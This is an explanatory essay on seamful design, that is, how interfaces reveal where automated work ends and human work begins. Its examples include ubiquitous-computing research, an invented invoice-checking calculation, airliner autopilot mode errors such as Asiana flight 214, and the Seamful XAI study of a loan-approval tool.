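# Showing the Boundary Between Automated and Human Work in AI Interfaces

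## What a seam is, and why a designer might show it

In human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, a seam is a place where different parts of a system meet. The parts can be two wireless networks, a program and the office where people use it, or a machine's work and a person's. Seamless design hides the seams so that users don't have to think about them, while seamful design involves choosing which seams to show and which to hide, so that users can act on what they see.

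The idea came out of research on networks and portable computers in the 1990s. It matters again because much software now does part of a job and leaves the rest to a person. An autopilot flies until the pilot takes over. A program posts most of a company's invoices and a clerk posts the others. An AI system writes code and an engineer approves it. Someone who can't see where the automated work stops and the human work starts may not know which parts no person has looked at.

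*Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, by Chalmers and MacColl, gives the example of a mobile phone, which shows one seam and hides another. The phone displays bars for signal strength, so a user who sees only one bar can walk somewhere better before making a call. It hides the switch from one cell (the area that one mast serves) to the next, which almost nobody wants to hear about. Some phones could display the current cell, and one of the two researchers had turned this on, though presumably most users had not.

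### Where the idea came from

Mark Weiser was a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the main advocate of what he called ubiquitous computing. Each person would have many small computers, spread through rooms and pockets, and there would be so many that they should be nearly invisible. Yet in *Building Invisible Interfaces*, a talk from November 1994, he put "seamless" on a slide headed "Two misleading concepts" and gave the goal as "seamful systems, with beautiful seams" (Weiser, 1994). He asked whether a seamless building would be one in which you never notice that you have moved from place to place. He wrote that making everything the same is easy, and that the hard part is letting each thing be itself alongside other things.

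Weiser's slides are terse, but an example he used around the laboratory, and described to Chalmers and MacColl in conversation, gives a better idea of what he meant. The usual way to integrate a paint program and a text editor seamlessly is to make one primary and cut the other down to fit, or else to leave the user patching together pieces of two kinds. Weiser wanted the user to be able to brush some letters by hand, run the editor's search-and-replace over them, and then lay a colour wash over the result. Each tool would keep all its capabilities, and the user would know which one was in use.

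That is a seam between two tools, but elsewhere in the talk Weiser came closer to the question of what to put on a screen. The speed of a wireless connection varies during use, and he listed how much of this variation to hide from users as an open research problem. He also suggested colouring every button on a portable computer according to how much battery power pressing it would use. Under that suggestion he wrote "will users stand for this?", which is still a fair question about any proposal to show users more.

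Matthew Chalmers and his colleagues at the University of Glasgow built a research programme on the remark about beautiful seams. They had noticed that companies and funding bodies took Weiser's "invisible" to mean "seamless", when he had meant only that a good tool does not intrude. They also doubted that seamlessness was practical. Sensors are inaccurate, wireless coverage has holes, and money for fixing either runs out, so users will run into the seams whatever the designer intends.

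Chalmers and MacColl give an example from their group's own museum guide, a system in a Glasgow exhibition that let three people visit together. One walked round the room with a handheld computer, one moved through a virtual-reality model of it, and one used a web page. Each saw the others as points on a map or figures in the model. The two online visitors had exact positions, but the position of the person in the room came from ultrasonic sensors. These were accurate to within about half a metre half of the time and within 1.83 metres 95 per cent of the time, so the figure on the map would jump by up to two metres. Visitors coped by telling each other where they were, but the jumps sometimes made it hard to establish what everyone was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that they had been "excessively seamless", because they had shown an estimated position as if it were exact. A blurred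 patch might have served people better than a sharp point.

The clearest case of users benefiting from a seam is a street game from the same period, *Can You See Me Now?*, which ran for two days in Sheffield in 2001. Three runners with handheld computers and GPS receivers chased 214 online players across a map of the city. GPS error ranged from 4 to 106 metres and was small in open spaces and large in narrow streets. On the first day the runners struggled to catch many players. By the second they had worked out where reception was good, and they waited for players to wander into those areas before giving chase, which shifted the balance of the game. The game illustrates how a seam can be useful, but it is weak evidence for showing seams to users. The designers hadn't marked the gaps, so the runners learned them by running around, and a day's practice would presumably have made them better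 at catching players anyway.

The Glasgow group then made the gaps visible in a prototype for archaeological surveys. It overlaid squares of measured wireless signal strength on an aerial photograph on a handheld screen, so that surveyors could see where to walk to send data back to a shared database. Broll and Benford, in *Seamful Design for Location-Based Mobile Games*, went further with *Tycoon*, a trading game for phones that made the phone's technical limits part of the play.

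Chalmers and MacColl also describe four policies for handling information that may be wrong, which they credit to Steve Benford. A pessimistic design shows only what is known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one shows the uncertainty openly, and an opportunistic one makes use of the uncertainty. The museum map was optimistic, and any AI interface that presents a guess and a looked-up fact in the same typeface is arguably optimistic too.

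Inman and Ribes (2019) argued against treating this as a quarrel between two camps. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), their point is that no system reveals everything. Every design shows some boundaries and hides others, even if the designer never thought about seams. Hengesbach (2022) quotes their phrase for what Weiser had been calling for, "strategic revelation". Being strategic also means leaving some things hidden, since a phone that reported every event on its radio would be no more helpful than one with no signal bars.

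The question then becomes what to reveal, when and how, rather than whether to reveal anything. Lincroft and colleagues draw on a rule from Chalmers and Galani that users should be able to open up a seam when their task is to understand or change the mechanism beneath it. What they then see should be robust, simple and easy to manipulate. A warning icon that users can't click on doesn't meet these conditions.

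### Two senses of the word

The literature on AI uses "seam" in two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first kind of seam is the assumption mismatch. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) defines seams in AI as mismatches between what people assumed when designing and developing a system and the conditions in which others use it. Its study of a lending tool is the main example of the approach. A mismatch can arise, for instance, when a company trains a system on data from North America and a customer installs it in South Asia. The screen may show nothing odd, so a user would have to learn about the mismatch from someone who knew how the developers built the system.

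The second is the work boundary, where a task, a decision or control passes between a person and a machine, or where their contributions meet. It can be a moment, such as when an autopilot disconnects and the pilot has the controls. A handoff is this transfer of a task or control, in either direction. A work boundary can also lie inside a finished object. For example, a report may contain four paragraphs written by a person and three by a language model, with no visible difference between them.

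A work boundary and an assumption mismatch can each occur without the other. A spam filter tuned on English mail but now used on Finnish mail has a bad assumption mismatch but hardly any work boundary, since nobody shares the job with it. A writer who lets a well-suited program finish a sentence creates a work boundary, though there may be no mismatch. When both are present, a reviewer can use the work boundary to see which parts the machine did, and the mismatch, if anyone has recorded it, to understand why those parts might be wrong.

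Both come from an older, broader use of the term. *Seamful Spaces*, an article that draws on six years of fieldwork with two scattered teams of scientists, treats seams as places where several infrastructures overlap without fitting together, and describes how people work creatively across them. The work boundary, the main subject from here on, is also a seam in that sense, because one of the mismatched parts is a person.

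### The case for hiding the join

Seamlessness has acquired a slightly bad name among researchers who write about seams, and the case for it is better than that suggests.

Weiser emphasized that a good tool goes unnoticed in use. A good pencil doesn't distract from the writing, and people notice a pencil when it is blunt. A car of the time had twenty or thirty electric motors, and drivers lost nothing by ignoring them. *The World is not a Desktop*, an essay he published earlier in 1994, describes a blind man who feels the street through his cane but does not feel the cane. Paying attention to a tool generally takes attention away from the task.

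He also asked his audience to remember the last time they had spent several productive hours on something. He suggested that it had taken them about half an hour to become engaged, after which they stopped noticing the time or the room. If that is even roughly right, a notice that takes two seconds to read can disrupt someone's work for much longer, because they may need time to become engaged again.

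The argument also has an economic version. People hand work to a machine so that they can stop doing it. A clerk who must study the history of every invoice the software posted might as well have posted them all, and a programmer who reads a full account of each step an AI system took spends time reading logs instead of writing code. Some users can't make use of the extra detail anyway. Ehsan and colleagues, who advocate showing more, cite studies in which technical explanations burdened people who lacked the background or motivation to engage with them.

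The strength of the case for hiding a seam depends on what happens when the machine's part goes wrong. Hiding the handover between phone cells is good design because the handover rarely fails, the user finds out at once if it does (the call drops), and the user could have done little about it. The case is weaker when those conditions don't hold. A wrong figure in a ledger can go unnoticed until the supplier complains, though the clerk could have corrected it in a minute if something had prompted a check. Chalmers and MacColl never claimed that seams should always be visible, and placed hiding and showing them on a continuum.

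### The case for showing it

Showing the work boundary is supposed to help people oversee an automated system and rely on it appropriately. Oversight means monitoring the system with the ability to understand, correct, stop or overrule it, so a person who can only watch is not exercising oversight. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. People can also reject output that is right, so making users more suspicious is not in itself an improvement.

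People can correct only what they notice, and noticing takes attention. Advocates of seamless design rightly insist that attention is scarce, and they conclude that designers should ask for as little of it as possible. Advocates of visible seams also accept that attention is scarce, but argue that since users will do a little checking anyway, they should have some idea where to check. A visible boundary can direct their attention to the places where a human check would be most useful.

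Some ways of showing a boundary also demand much more attention than others. Weiser's talk included an eight-foot string by Natalie Jeremijenko that hung from the ceiling on a small motor wired to the office network. Each packet of data gave the string a tenth of a turn, so it wiggled when the network was quiet and spun madly when it was busy, and people could hear it without looking up. This kind of display takes almost no attention until something changes. A dialogue box that requires a click before every action is at the other extreme, and much of the practical difficulty is in choosing between them.

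The need for such signals predates AI by decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants in which a control system ran the process and a human operator stood by. She argued that automating a process may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. Under what she called the "classic" approach, the designer automates the normal running of the plant and leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator mostly monitors and occasionally has to take over when the process is already in trouble, having had few chances to practise the skills required. The central irony is that a more advanced control system may make the human contribution more crucial. Bainbridge concluded that an automated system is still a system of people and machines. The lesson for the work boundary is that somebody who receives control rarely and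 at short notice has an unusually strong need to know what the machine has been doing and what it has just stopped doing.

Showing the boundary is most likely to fail at the last step, because people may not look at it or may misunderstand it. Research on explanations of AI output is discouraging. Ehsan and colleagues cite repeated findings that popular kinds of explanation can lead users to trust a model too much when its prediction is wrong. Lincroft and colleagues report a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the result. Users assumed that highlighted regions had caused the result even though the model did not rely on them.

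Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect how a language model arrives at its next word. In a workshop before they built it, they showed thirteen philosophy graduate students a heatmap of the model's internal layers, the standard research display. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the picture to the model. The finished tool displays each layer's state as readable words and pieces of words. When the researchers compared PatchLens with an existing teaching tool among 61 non-experts, they could not detect a difference in what people knew afterwards, and PatchLens users attributed their difficulties to the interface rather than the material.

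None of these studies tested a plain sign of who did what. A sign such as "the software posted this one" is much easier to understand than a map of a model's layers, so misunderstanding may be the lesser worry for work boundaries. It is less certain that people will look at the sign or learn anything useful from it.

### An invented example: 400 invoices

The second of those doubts can be put in numbers. The following office is made up.

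Software posts 360 of 400 invoices to the accounts, and a clerk posts the other 40. Twelve are wrong, all posted by the software, but nobody knows this yet. There is time to recheck 60. We assume for now that a recheck always finds any error.

If the ledger does not record who posted each invoice, the clerk can only draw 60 at random from all 400, which catches 60 × 12/400, or 1.8 errors on average. If every invoice carries a provenance mark, a sign showing whether the software or a person posted it, the clerk can skip the 40 that people posted and draw 60 from the software's 360. That catches 60 × 12/360, or 2.0 errors on average. Making the work boundary fully visible therefore catches an average of 0.2 more errors.

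Now suppose the software also marks the 60 invoices where it had to guess, for example because the supplier's name didn't exactly match any account, and that these contain 9 of the 12 errors. The clerk checks those 60 and catches all 9 errors.

The plain mark helps so little because the software did nine-tenths of the work, so knowing which invoices it posted rules out only 40 of the 400. Had the software posted just 100 of them, with the same twelve errors, the mark would have raised the number of errors caught from 1.8 to 7.2. A mark that shows only who did the work is therefore most useful for finding errors when the machine does a small share of it, though it may have other uses, such as being truthful with customers. The example also assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes. If the clerk does, a reviewer who skips the clerk's 40 invoices will miss them.

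The mark for guesses is powerful because it separates invoices with very different error rates, 15 per cent among the 60 marked and 1 per cent among the other 300. It works only if the errors are concentrated among the software's guesses. If the marks fell at random, the clerk would again catch an average of 2.0 errors. If the software had erred mainly by finding clean matches to the wrong account, and only one of the twelve errors lay among the marked invoices, a clerk who followed the marks would catch one, fewer than by checking invoices at random. Even in the good case, three errors remain among the unmarked 300, and the clerk now has less reason to look for them.

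The last assumption is that a recheck always works. A clerk who is tired, or has come to think of the marks as a formality, might spot only one error in three. That clerk would still find 3 errors in the 60 marked invoices, more than the 2.0 a flawless checker would find in any 60 of the software's invoices if there were no guess marks. The advantage disappears if the clerk catches only two errors in nine. Below that rate, the clerk would find more errors by carefully checking any 60 invoices the software had posted, with no guess marks.

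## Aircraft autopilots: displays that show which mode is in control

A mark on an invoice helps only if the clerk looks at it and understands it. Airline cockpits are a good place to study whether people look at and understand this kind of information. For decades, airliners have displayed which automatic function is flying the aircraft, and pilots have years of training and a strong interest in reading that display correctly.

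### Modes and the mode annunciator

The autopilot on a modern airliner often has more than twenty modes. A mode determines what the automation controls and what it aims for. Altitude hold keeps the aircraft at one height, while vertical speed makes it climb or descend at a set number of feet per minute. The most automatic modes follow a route that the pilots have typed in. The autothrottle, a separate system that moves the engine thrust levers, has its own modes.

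Speed control is the confusing part. Pilots can slow an aircraft by reducing thrust or by raising the nose, and the automation can use either method. In some modes, the autothrottle adds thrust when the aircraft gets too slow. In others, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle does something else. A pilot who changes mode to descend may therefore also change what controls the speed, without thinking about speed.

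Pilots select modes with buttons and knobs on a control panel, but modes also change by themselves. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA (Sarter and Woods, 1993), describes two ways this happens. The autopilot may reach a target, such as a chosen altitude, and switch from climbing to levelling off, or it may switch to protect the aircraft. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 sets a climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to another mode, and the rate of descent can change dramatically without any pilot input. Pilots can also change modes by accident. AeroSafety World (2008) printed a DC-9 captain's report that the first officer, while cleaning the controls with a wet wipe, had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb.

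The mode annunciator is a row of abbreviations, typically along the top of each pilot's main flight display, that shows the current modes of the autopilot and autothrottle. It also shows any "armed" mode, meaning one that will take over when some condition is met.

This makes the annunciator an incomplete display of the work boundary, because it shows what the automation is doing but pilots have to work out what that leaves to them. On a Boeing 777, HOLD in the autothrottle's space means that the thrust levers will stay where they are until a pilot moves them. If the autopilot is also off, controlling the speed is entirely up to the pilots, but the display doesn't state this. The word "hold" is arguably unhelpful, since in altitude hold the automation keeps the altitude steady for the pilot, whereas in the autothrottle's HOLD it leaves the thrust levers alone.

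### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. Sarter and Woods argued that the idea, which came from research on devices such as word processors, needed extending. Unlike a word processor, which acts only in response to its user, an autopilot carries on for hours and changes mode along the way, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

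Sarter and Woods used "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Without it, pilots often experience an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they did not expect. Sarter and Woods quote human-factors researcher Earl Wiener's list of the most common questions on an automated flight deck, which begins with "what is it doing?", and add another: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

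Researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking how the automation had surprised them. The 135 who replied described many kinds of trouble, with 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and ten of difficulty keeping track of which target the aircraft was following. These counts can't show how common such surprises are, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and those with a memorable experience were presumably more likely to reply. Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots gives a better idea, since about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them.

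Sarter and Woods then put twenty airline pilots in a simulator and gave them situations that tested their knowledge of the modes. In one, the pilots had to abandon a take-off while the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Thirteen did not realize the autothrottle was in control, so they did not disconnect it to get full control of the levers. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had been trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.

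Some of the pilots who got this wrong could describe the settings correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods called this knowledge "inert" because the pilots had it but did not use it when they needed it. In another test, air traffic control told the pilots to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to disengage the approach mode, and fourteen also "knew" at least one inappropriate way that could have delayed them.

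Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, a single altitude selection changed how the automation controlled its speed. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realizing that the aircraft was already within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously set. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which reduced the engines to idle and maintained the selected speed by descending steeply. Because the pilot expected no mode change, he may not have been watching the mode annunciator closely. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

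Sarter and Woods blamed both pilots' faulty mental models of the automation and displays that made its behaviour hard to follow. Their simulator results could not separate these two causes very well, because a pilot who fails to react to a mode change might have missed the sign, or might have seen it and not known what it meant.

### Where pilots look

Sarter studied that problem with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens in a paper published in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several difficult events involving the automation. The researchers recorded what the pilots did, tested their understanding of the modes, and tracked their eye movements.

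The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at indications of how the automation was set up. They frequently did not check that the system had accepted a mode they selected, and frequently missed automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at the annunciator but did not think about it enough to understand how the mode would affect the aircraft's behaviour.

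The last finding is the most troubling for designers of such displays, because making a sign larger or brighter can help people who overlook it but does little for someone who has already looked at it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, draw a related lesson from the 2007 study, that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. They add that an operator can also be aware of information without having looked at it.

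Watching the speed and altitude is a sensible use of pilots' limited attention. The wrong mode is dangerous mainly because it eventually produces a wrong speed, altitude or direction, and a pilot who watches those closely should catch the error whatever the annunciator shows. This works only if pilots keep watching the speed when they believe the automation is controlling it. The simulator study of twenty pilots can't establish how often missed modes cause harm on real flights.

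### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, which has become a standard example of mode error.

A trainee captain with 33.5 hours of airline flying on the 777 was at the controls. The experienced captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent largely for themselves. They were still 450 feet too high about five nautical miles from the runway. Lacagnina (2014) writes in *Mismanaged Descent*, drawing on the NTSB's report, that the trainee had also set 3,000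 feet on the control panel, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing.

To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began to climb towards that altitude. The pilot switched off the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD.

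| What the pilot flying did | Autothrottle | What controlled airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Descended in vertical speed mode | Speed mode | The autothrottle, by changing thrust |
| Selected flight level change, with 3,000 feet set | Thrust mode, levers moving forward | The autopilot, by raising the nose |
| Switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | HOLD | The pilots alone |

Responsibility for airspeed had moved from the machine to the crew in well under two minutes. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he moved the levers. FlightGlobal reported that he told investigators he was "astonished" when it did not. He also thought that a protective feature would reactivate the autothrottle if the aircraft became dangerously slow. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD.

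The display announced the mode change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed, according to an AeroSafety World report on a presentation by two of the investigators. The airline's procedures required the pilot flying to call out his selection of flight level change, but he did not, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

At first, the error could not be detected from the speed, because the aircraft was still too fast and a working autothrottle would also have kept the thrust low while it slowed down. At 500 feet it was flying at the intended 137 knots. A working autothrottle would then have added thrust, but the engines stayed at idle and the speed kept falling. According to the investigators, the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was below 100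 feet and could no longer climb away.

William Bramble, one of the investigators, explained the delay by saying that expectation drives where people look. The crew thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they paid less attention to it. This weakens the argument that pilots can safely rely on speed and altitude. A pilot's belief about which tasks the machine is handling partly determines what the pilot checks, so someone who wrongly thinks the machine is handling a task will tend not to look at the evidence that it isn't.

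The crew had another chance to return speed control to the machine. Each pilot had a flight director, which shows where to point the nose, and having both off at the same time would have reset the autothrottle to speed mode. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the board's meeting, shows that they turned one off and left the other on. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) confirms that having both off would have maintained the approach speed of 137 knots. The connection between the switches and the autothrottle was far from obvious, and Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention it.

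### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* identifies the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, accidental deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it lists include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of these systems, and fatigue.

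According to KQED, Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it after the pilot's intervention, and that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing defended HOLD because it left pilots ultimately in charge. This defense has some merit. Roger Cox, the other investigator, explained that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to make a temporary adjustment, whereas with HOLD the system gives way when a pilot moves the levers. But he also estimated, as quoted in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, that low-speed protection in HOLD would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

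The NTSB issued 27 recommendations. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, it asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle, including a demonstration of when it does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such interfaces more intuitive, and for work on an alert that would account for speed, height and the time engines need to respond. The NTSB recommended that Asiana's training reinforce the spoken callouts pilots make when they change modes.

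None of the fifteen recommendations to the regulator called for a more prominent mode annunciator. That seems right, because even if the pilot flying had read HOLD aloud, he would still have thought that the autothrottle would control the speed.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Long before this crash, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989, published in 1990) that automatic equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew too little feedback for when conditions stopped being normal. He rejected the view that accidents came from too much automation.

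Norman's clearest example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asked readers to imagine one captain who gives the controls to an autopilot and another who gives them to a first officer. In both cases, the flying is automatic as far as the captain is concerned. But the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more and wonder aloud why, while the autopilot made the same corrections silently.

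Norman thought it understandable that designers leave out this kind of feedback, since the device works without it. He concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more intelligent, because the existing kind could take over the work but not report on it.

The eye-tracking results look like a problem for him. The display showed the modes, so pilots had feedback if that means information on a screen, but they overlooked the modes or failed to understand what they meant.

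Norman anticipated this objection. He conceded that the crews in his cases technically had the information, since an autopilot physically turns the control wheel and anyone could have noticed its position. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal repeat of one case, a fuel leak, in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the original incident. Norman therefore used "feedback" to mean something more like a colleague's remark than a dial. The eye-tracking study supports him to the extent that it shows a dial can do little.

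This defence makes his claim hard to refute, because whenever a crew misses something on a display, one can conclude that the feedback was inadequate. A fair test would compare crews who get a spoken remark about a mode change with crews who get only the usual annunciation. Neither Norman's paper nor the eye-tracking study included that comparison.

Asiana 214 offers weak evidence that pilots respond more to spoken callouts than to silent mode changes. During the approach, the observer called out "sink rate" three times as the aircraft descended too fast. The pilots were slow to respond, but they did reduce the descent rate, whereas the silent mode change got no response. Later the instructor said "It's low", possibly meaning the airspeed. The pilot flying apparently took this to mean the flight path and pulled the nose up, which reduced the speed further. A useful remark would have had to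 name the task that had passed to him, for example by telling him that he now had to control the speed.

Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that made such remarks well. Existing attempts were liable to irritate pilots with constant comments, and cockpits already had too many alarms. Sarter and Woods suggested signalling mode changes with sound or vibration, because pilots' eyes are often busy. They also suggested a display of the automation's past and predicted behaviour. They were sceptical of requiring every crew member to agree to every input, since automation is supposed to save work.

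Norman's dismissal of overautomation also looks too strong. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use automation as much as possible, and the NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have recognized the falling speed and added power if he had had more practice flying by hand. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators losing the skills they need in an emergency. Better feedback might have prompted the pilot to take over sooner, but it would not have given him that practice.

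### Drivers

About fifteen years after *The "problem" of automation* (1990) was published, Norman added a note that the essay was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars. The terms for levels of driving automation create an opportunity for mode errors. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 stops watching the road while still responsible for everything the car does.

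Partial failures are probably harder to notice than complete ones. In many cars, the steering assistance can drop out when lane markings fade, while the speed control keeps working. The car still feels automated, much as the 777 still had its autothrottle switched on. Ordinary cruise control also leads drivers to form the expectation that misled the Asiana pilot. When a driver presses the accelerator to overtake and then releases it, the car returns to the set speed.

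Evidence about pilots can't establish how often drivers make these mistakes. Drivers have fewer modes to learn than pilots, and they can usually see the road ahead. But most have had no training in their car's modes, they have no second driver to cross-check them, and they may have only a second or two to react. If experienced airline pilots look at a mode display and miss its meaning, a small dashboard icon that changes colour is unlikely to be enough for drivers. A sound or a vibration in the steering wheel would be harder to miss, provided the driver knows that it means "you are steering now".

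## A lending tool that tells loan officers where it may be wrong

The Asiana crew missed a falling airspeed that was on their display, but when lending software wrongly turns down an applicant, the fact that would reveal the error may not be on the loan officer's screen. Ehsan and colleagues developed a way to find such facts and show them to the officer, which they call Seamful XAI. XAI stands for explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a result.

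### Four loans and a limit of three

In their scenario, Nadia is a senior loan officer who uses a program called Loandao to help her decide on applications. Loandao rejects Ahmed, who she knows is one of the bank's best customers. The explanation is a short list of the features of his application that counted in the result, and she can't find a mistake in it.

Loandao turned Ahmed down because of an outdated rule. It was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. New regulation in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known that Loandao still used the old limit, she could have asked for a manual underwriting review, in which a person assesses the risk of the loan.

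The researchers developed this story in nine sessions with loan officers who had used automated lending software, and they based Loandao's explanations on those the officers saw at work. Loandao applied its rule correctly, so its explanation is probably accurate for what it covers. Ehsan and colleagues distinguish between why a system produced a result, which a list of features can show, and why the system could not take something into account, which is what Nadia needs to know.

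Nadia formally decides every application, but the software effectively decides whenever she has no grounds to question it. Knowing about the assumption mismatch lets her identify where that should change. An applicant with two active loans is within both the old and new limits, and an applicant with six is over both. The limits give different results only for applicants with four or five loans, so a person should take over those rejections. As far as this rule is concerned, Nadia can keep using the software for everyone else.

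A general warning that Loandao may be wrong would not help her in this way, because it applies equally to every application. The outdated limit is more like the guess marks in the invoice example, which were useful because they picked out a small group with a high error rate. The outdated limit doesn't mean that Ahmed should get his loan, since the reviewer might find another reason to refuse him.

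### From a breakdown to a card

The design process is meant to find mismatches like this one, preferably before customers encounter them. Developers, designers and users can all take part, together or separately.

They start by imagining a breakdown, something that goes wrong when people use the system. For example, Loandao might reject good customers, or officers might accept whatever it recommends. The researchers encourage teams to think about different kinds of users at this point, and their scenario includes a junior officer who might run into problems that Nadia would avoid.

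The team then asks what it could do to make the breakdown happen. This step comes from a technique used by engineers in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power, who treat a failure as a goal and look for ways to achieve it. One participant in the study enjoyed the "super villain thinking". Another said that people's first impulse when they think of a breakdown is to stop it, so they may settle on a solution before they understand the problem.

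The team repeats the question for six stages of the system's life. If the breakdown is that Loandao rejects good customers, the answers might include these, some of which are adapted from what participants wrote:

1. Data collection: gather records mainly from one type of customer.
2. Model training: let the model depend too heavily on the credit score.
3. Model testing: test it only on applications from before the 2021 regulation.
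4. Data inputs in deployment: feed it reports from credit bureaus that contradict each other.
5. Use of outputs: keep officers from finding out how often their colleagues overrule it.
6. Updates and maintenance: leave the limit at three after the regulation changes.

Each answer is a potential seam, which the team writes down as a difference between what the designers expected and what could happen in reality. Participants found the wording hard at first, because a mismatch that is clear to a data scientist can still give a loan officer nothing to act on.

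Finally, the team decides which seams to show. A seam qualifies if it helps the user act on the recommendation in an informed way, contest it, or adapt the output to a use the designers didn't plan. The team can hide the rest. The chosen seams go on a "reflection card", which the software can display to the user. The researchers told participants to treat space on the card as scarce, so that they wouldn't fill it with every limitation.

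A completed card for Ahmed's case might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Breakdown | Loandao rejects customers who qualify under current rules |
| Stage | Updates and maintenance |
| Expectation | Loandao's limit on active loans matches the regulation |
| Reality | Loandao allows three; the regulation has allowed five since 2021 |
| Act | If a rejected applicant has four or five active loans, ask for a manual review |
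| Contest | Cite the 2021 regulation as the reason for not accepting the rejection |
| Adapt | Use the list of features as a checklist for the review, and ignore the recommendation |

Ehsan and colleagues would largely agree that the bank should just correct the limit. They expect a team to fix many of the mismatches it finds and to show users the ones it can't fix, or can't fix yet. They note that regulation can delay a model update. But changing a three to a five sounds easy, and if it is, the card is a stopgap until the bank makes the change.

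Other mismatches have no quick fix. Participants discussed radiotherapy planning software trained on North American data. One said that clinics in South Asia normally give higher doses per session because of machine problems and power cuts. A clinician there who knew where the data came from could adapt the software's plan, or reject it with good reason, even though nobody at the clinic could retrain the model.

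Cards can also become outdated. If the developers correct the limit but forget to update the card, officers will send applications for unnecessary review. The researchers suggest that teams repeat the process throughout the product's life, perhaps every quarter. That would help, but a rule that changed the day after a quarterly check could still cause three months of bad rejections before the next one.

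### What 43 people made of the process

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in individual video sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. The participants included data scientists, product managers, designers, researchers, specialists in AI ethics and five loan officers. All but one were new to seamful design. They watched an introduction, saw a worked example and then went through the steps for Loandao.

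They wrote 85 seams and chose 47 of them to show loan officers. Of those 47, 35 came from the three deployment stages, which cover what happens once people are using the system. Overreliance on the AI, which the researchers had grouped with automation bias and loss of skills, was the breakdown participants chose most often (17 times).

These counts partly reflect how the researchers set up the exercise. They gave deployment three of the six stages because they already believed most seams appear there, and they supplied sample breakdowns and seams to get people started. Still, an even spread across the stages would have put about 24 of the chosen seams in deployment, and the actual figure was 35. This suggests that participants thought officers most needed to know about problems that arise after the developers have finished.

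Every participant wrote a seam and could apply the idea to a project of their own. Many were enthusiastic, but the researchers had explained at the start why seams were supposed to help, and had favoured volunteers who showed motivation at sign-up. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative". The study did not measure whether the cards improved loan decisions, because no loan officer decided real applications with and without them.

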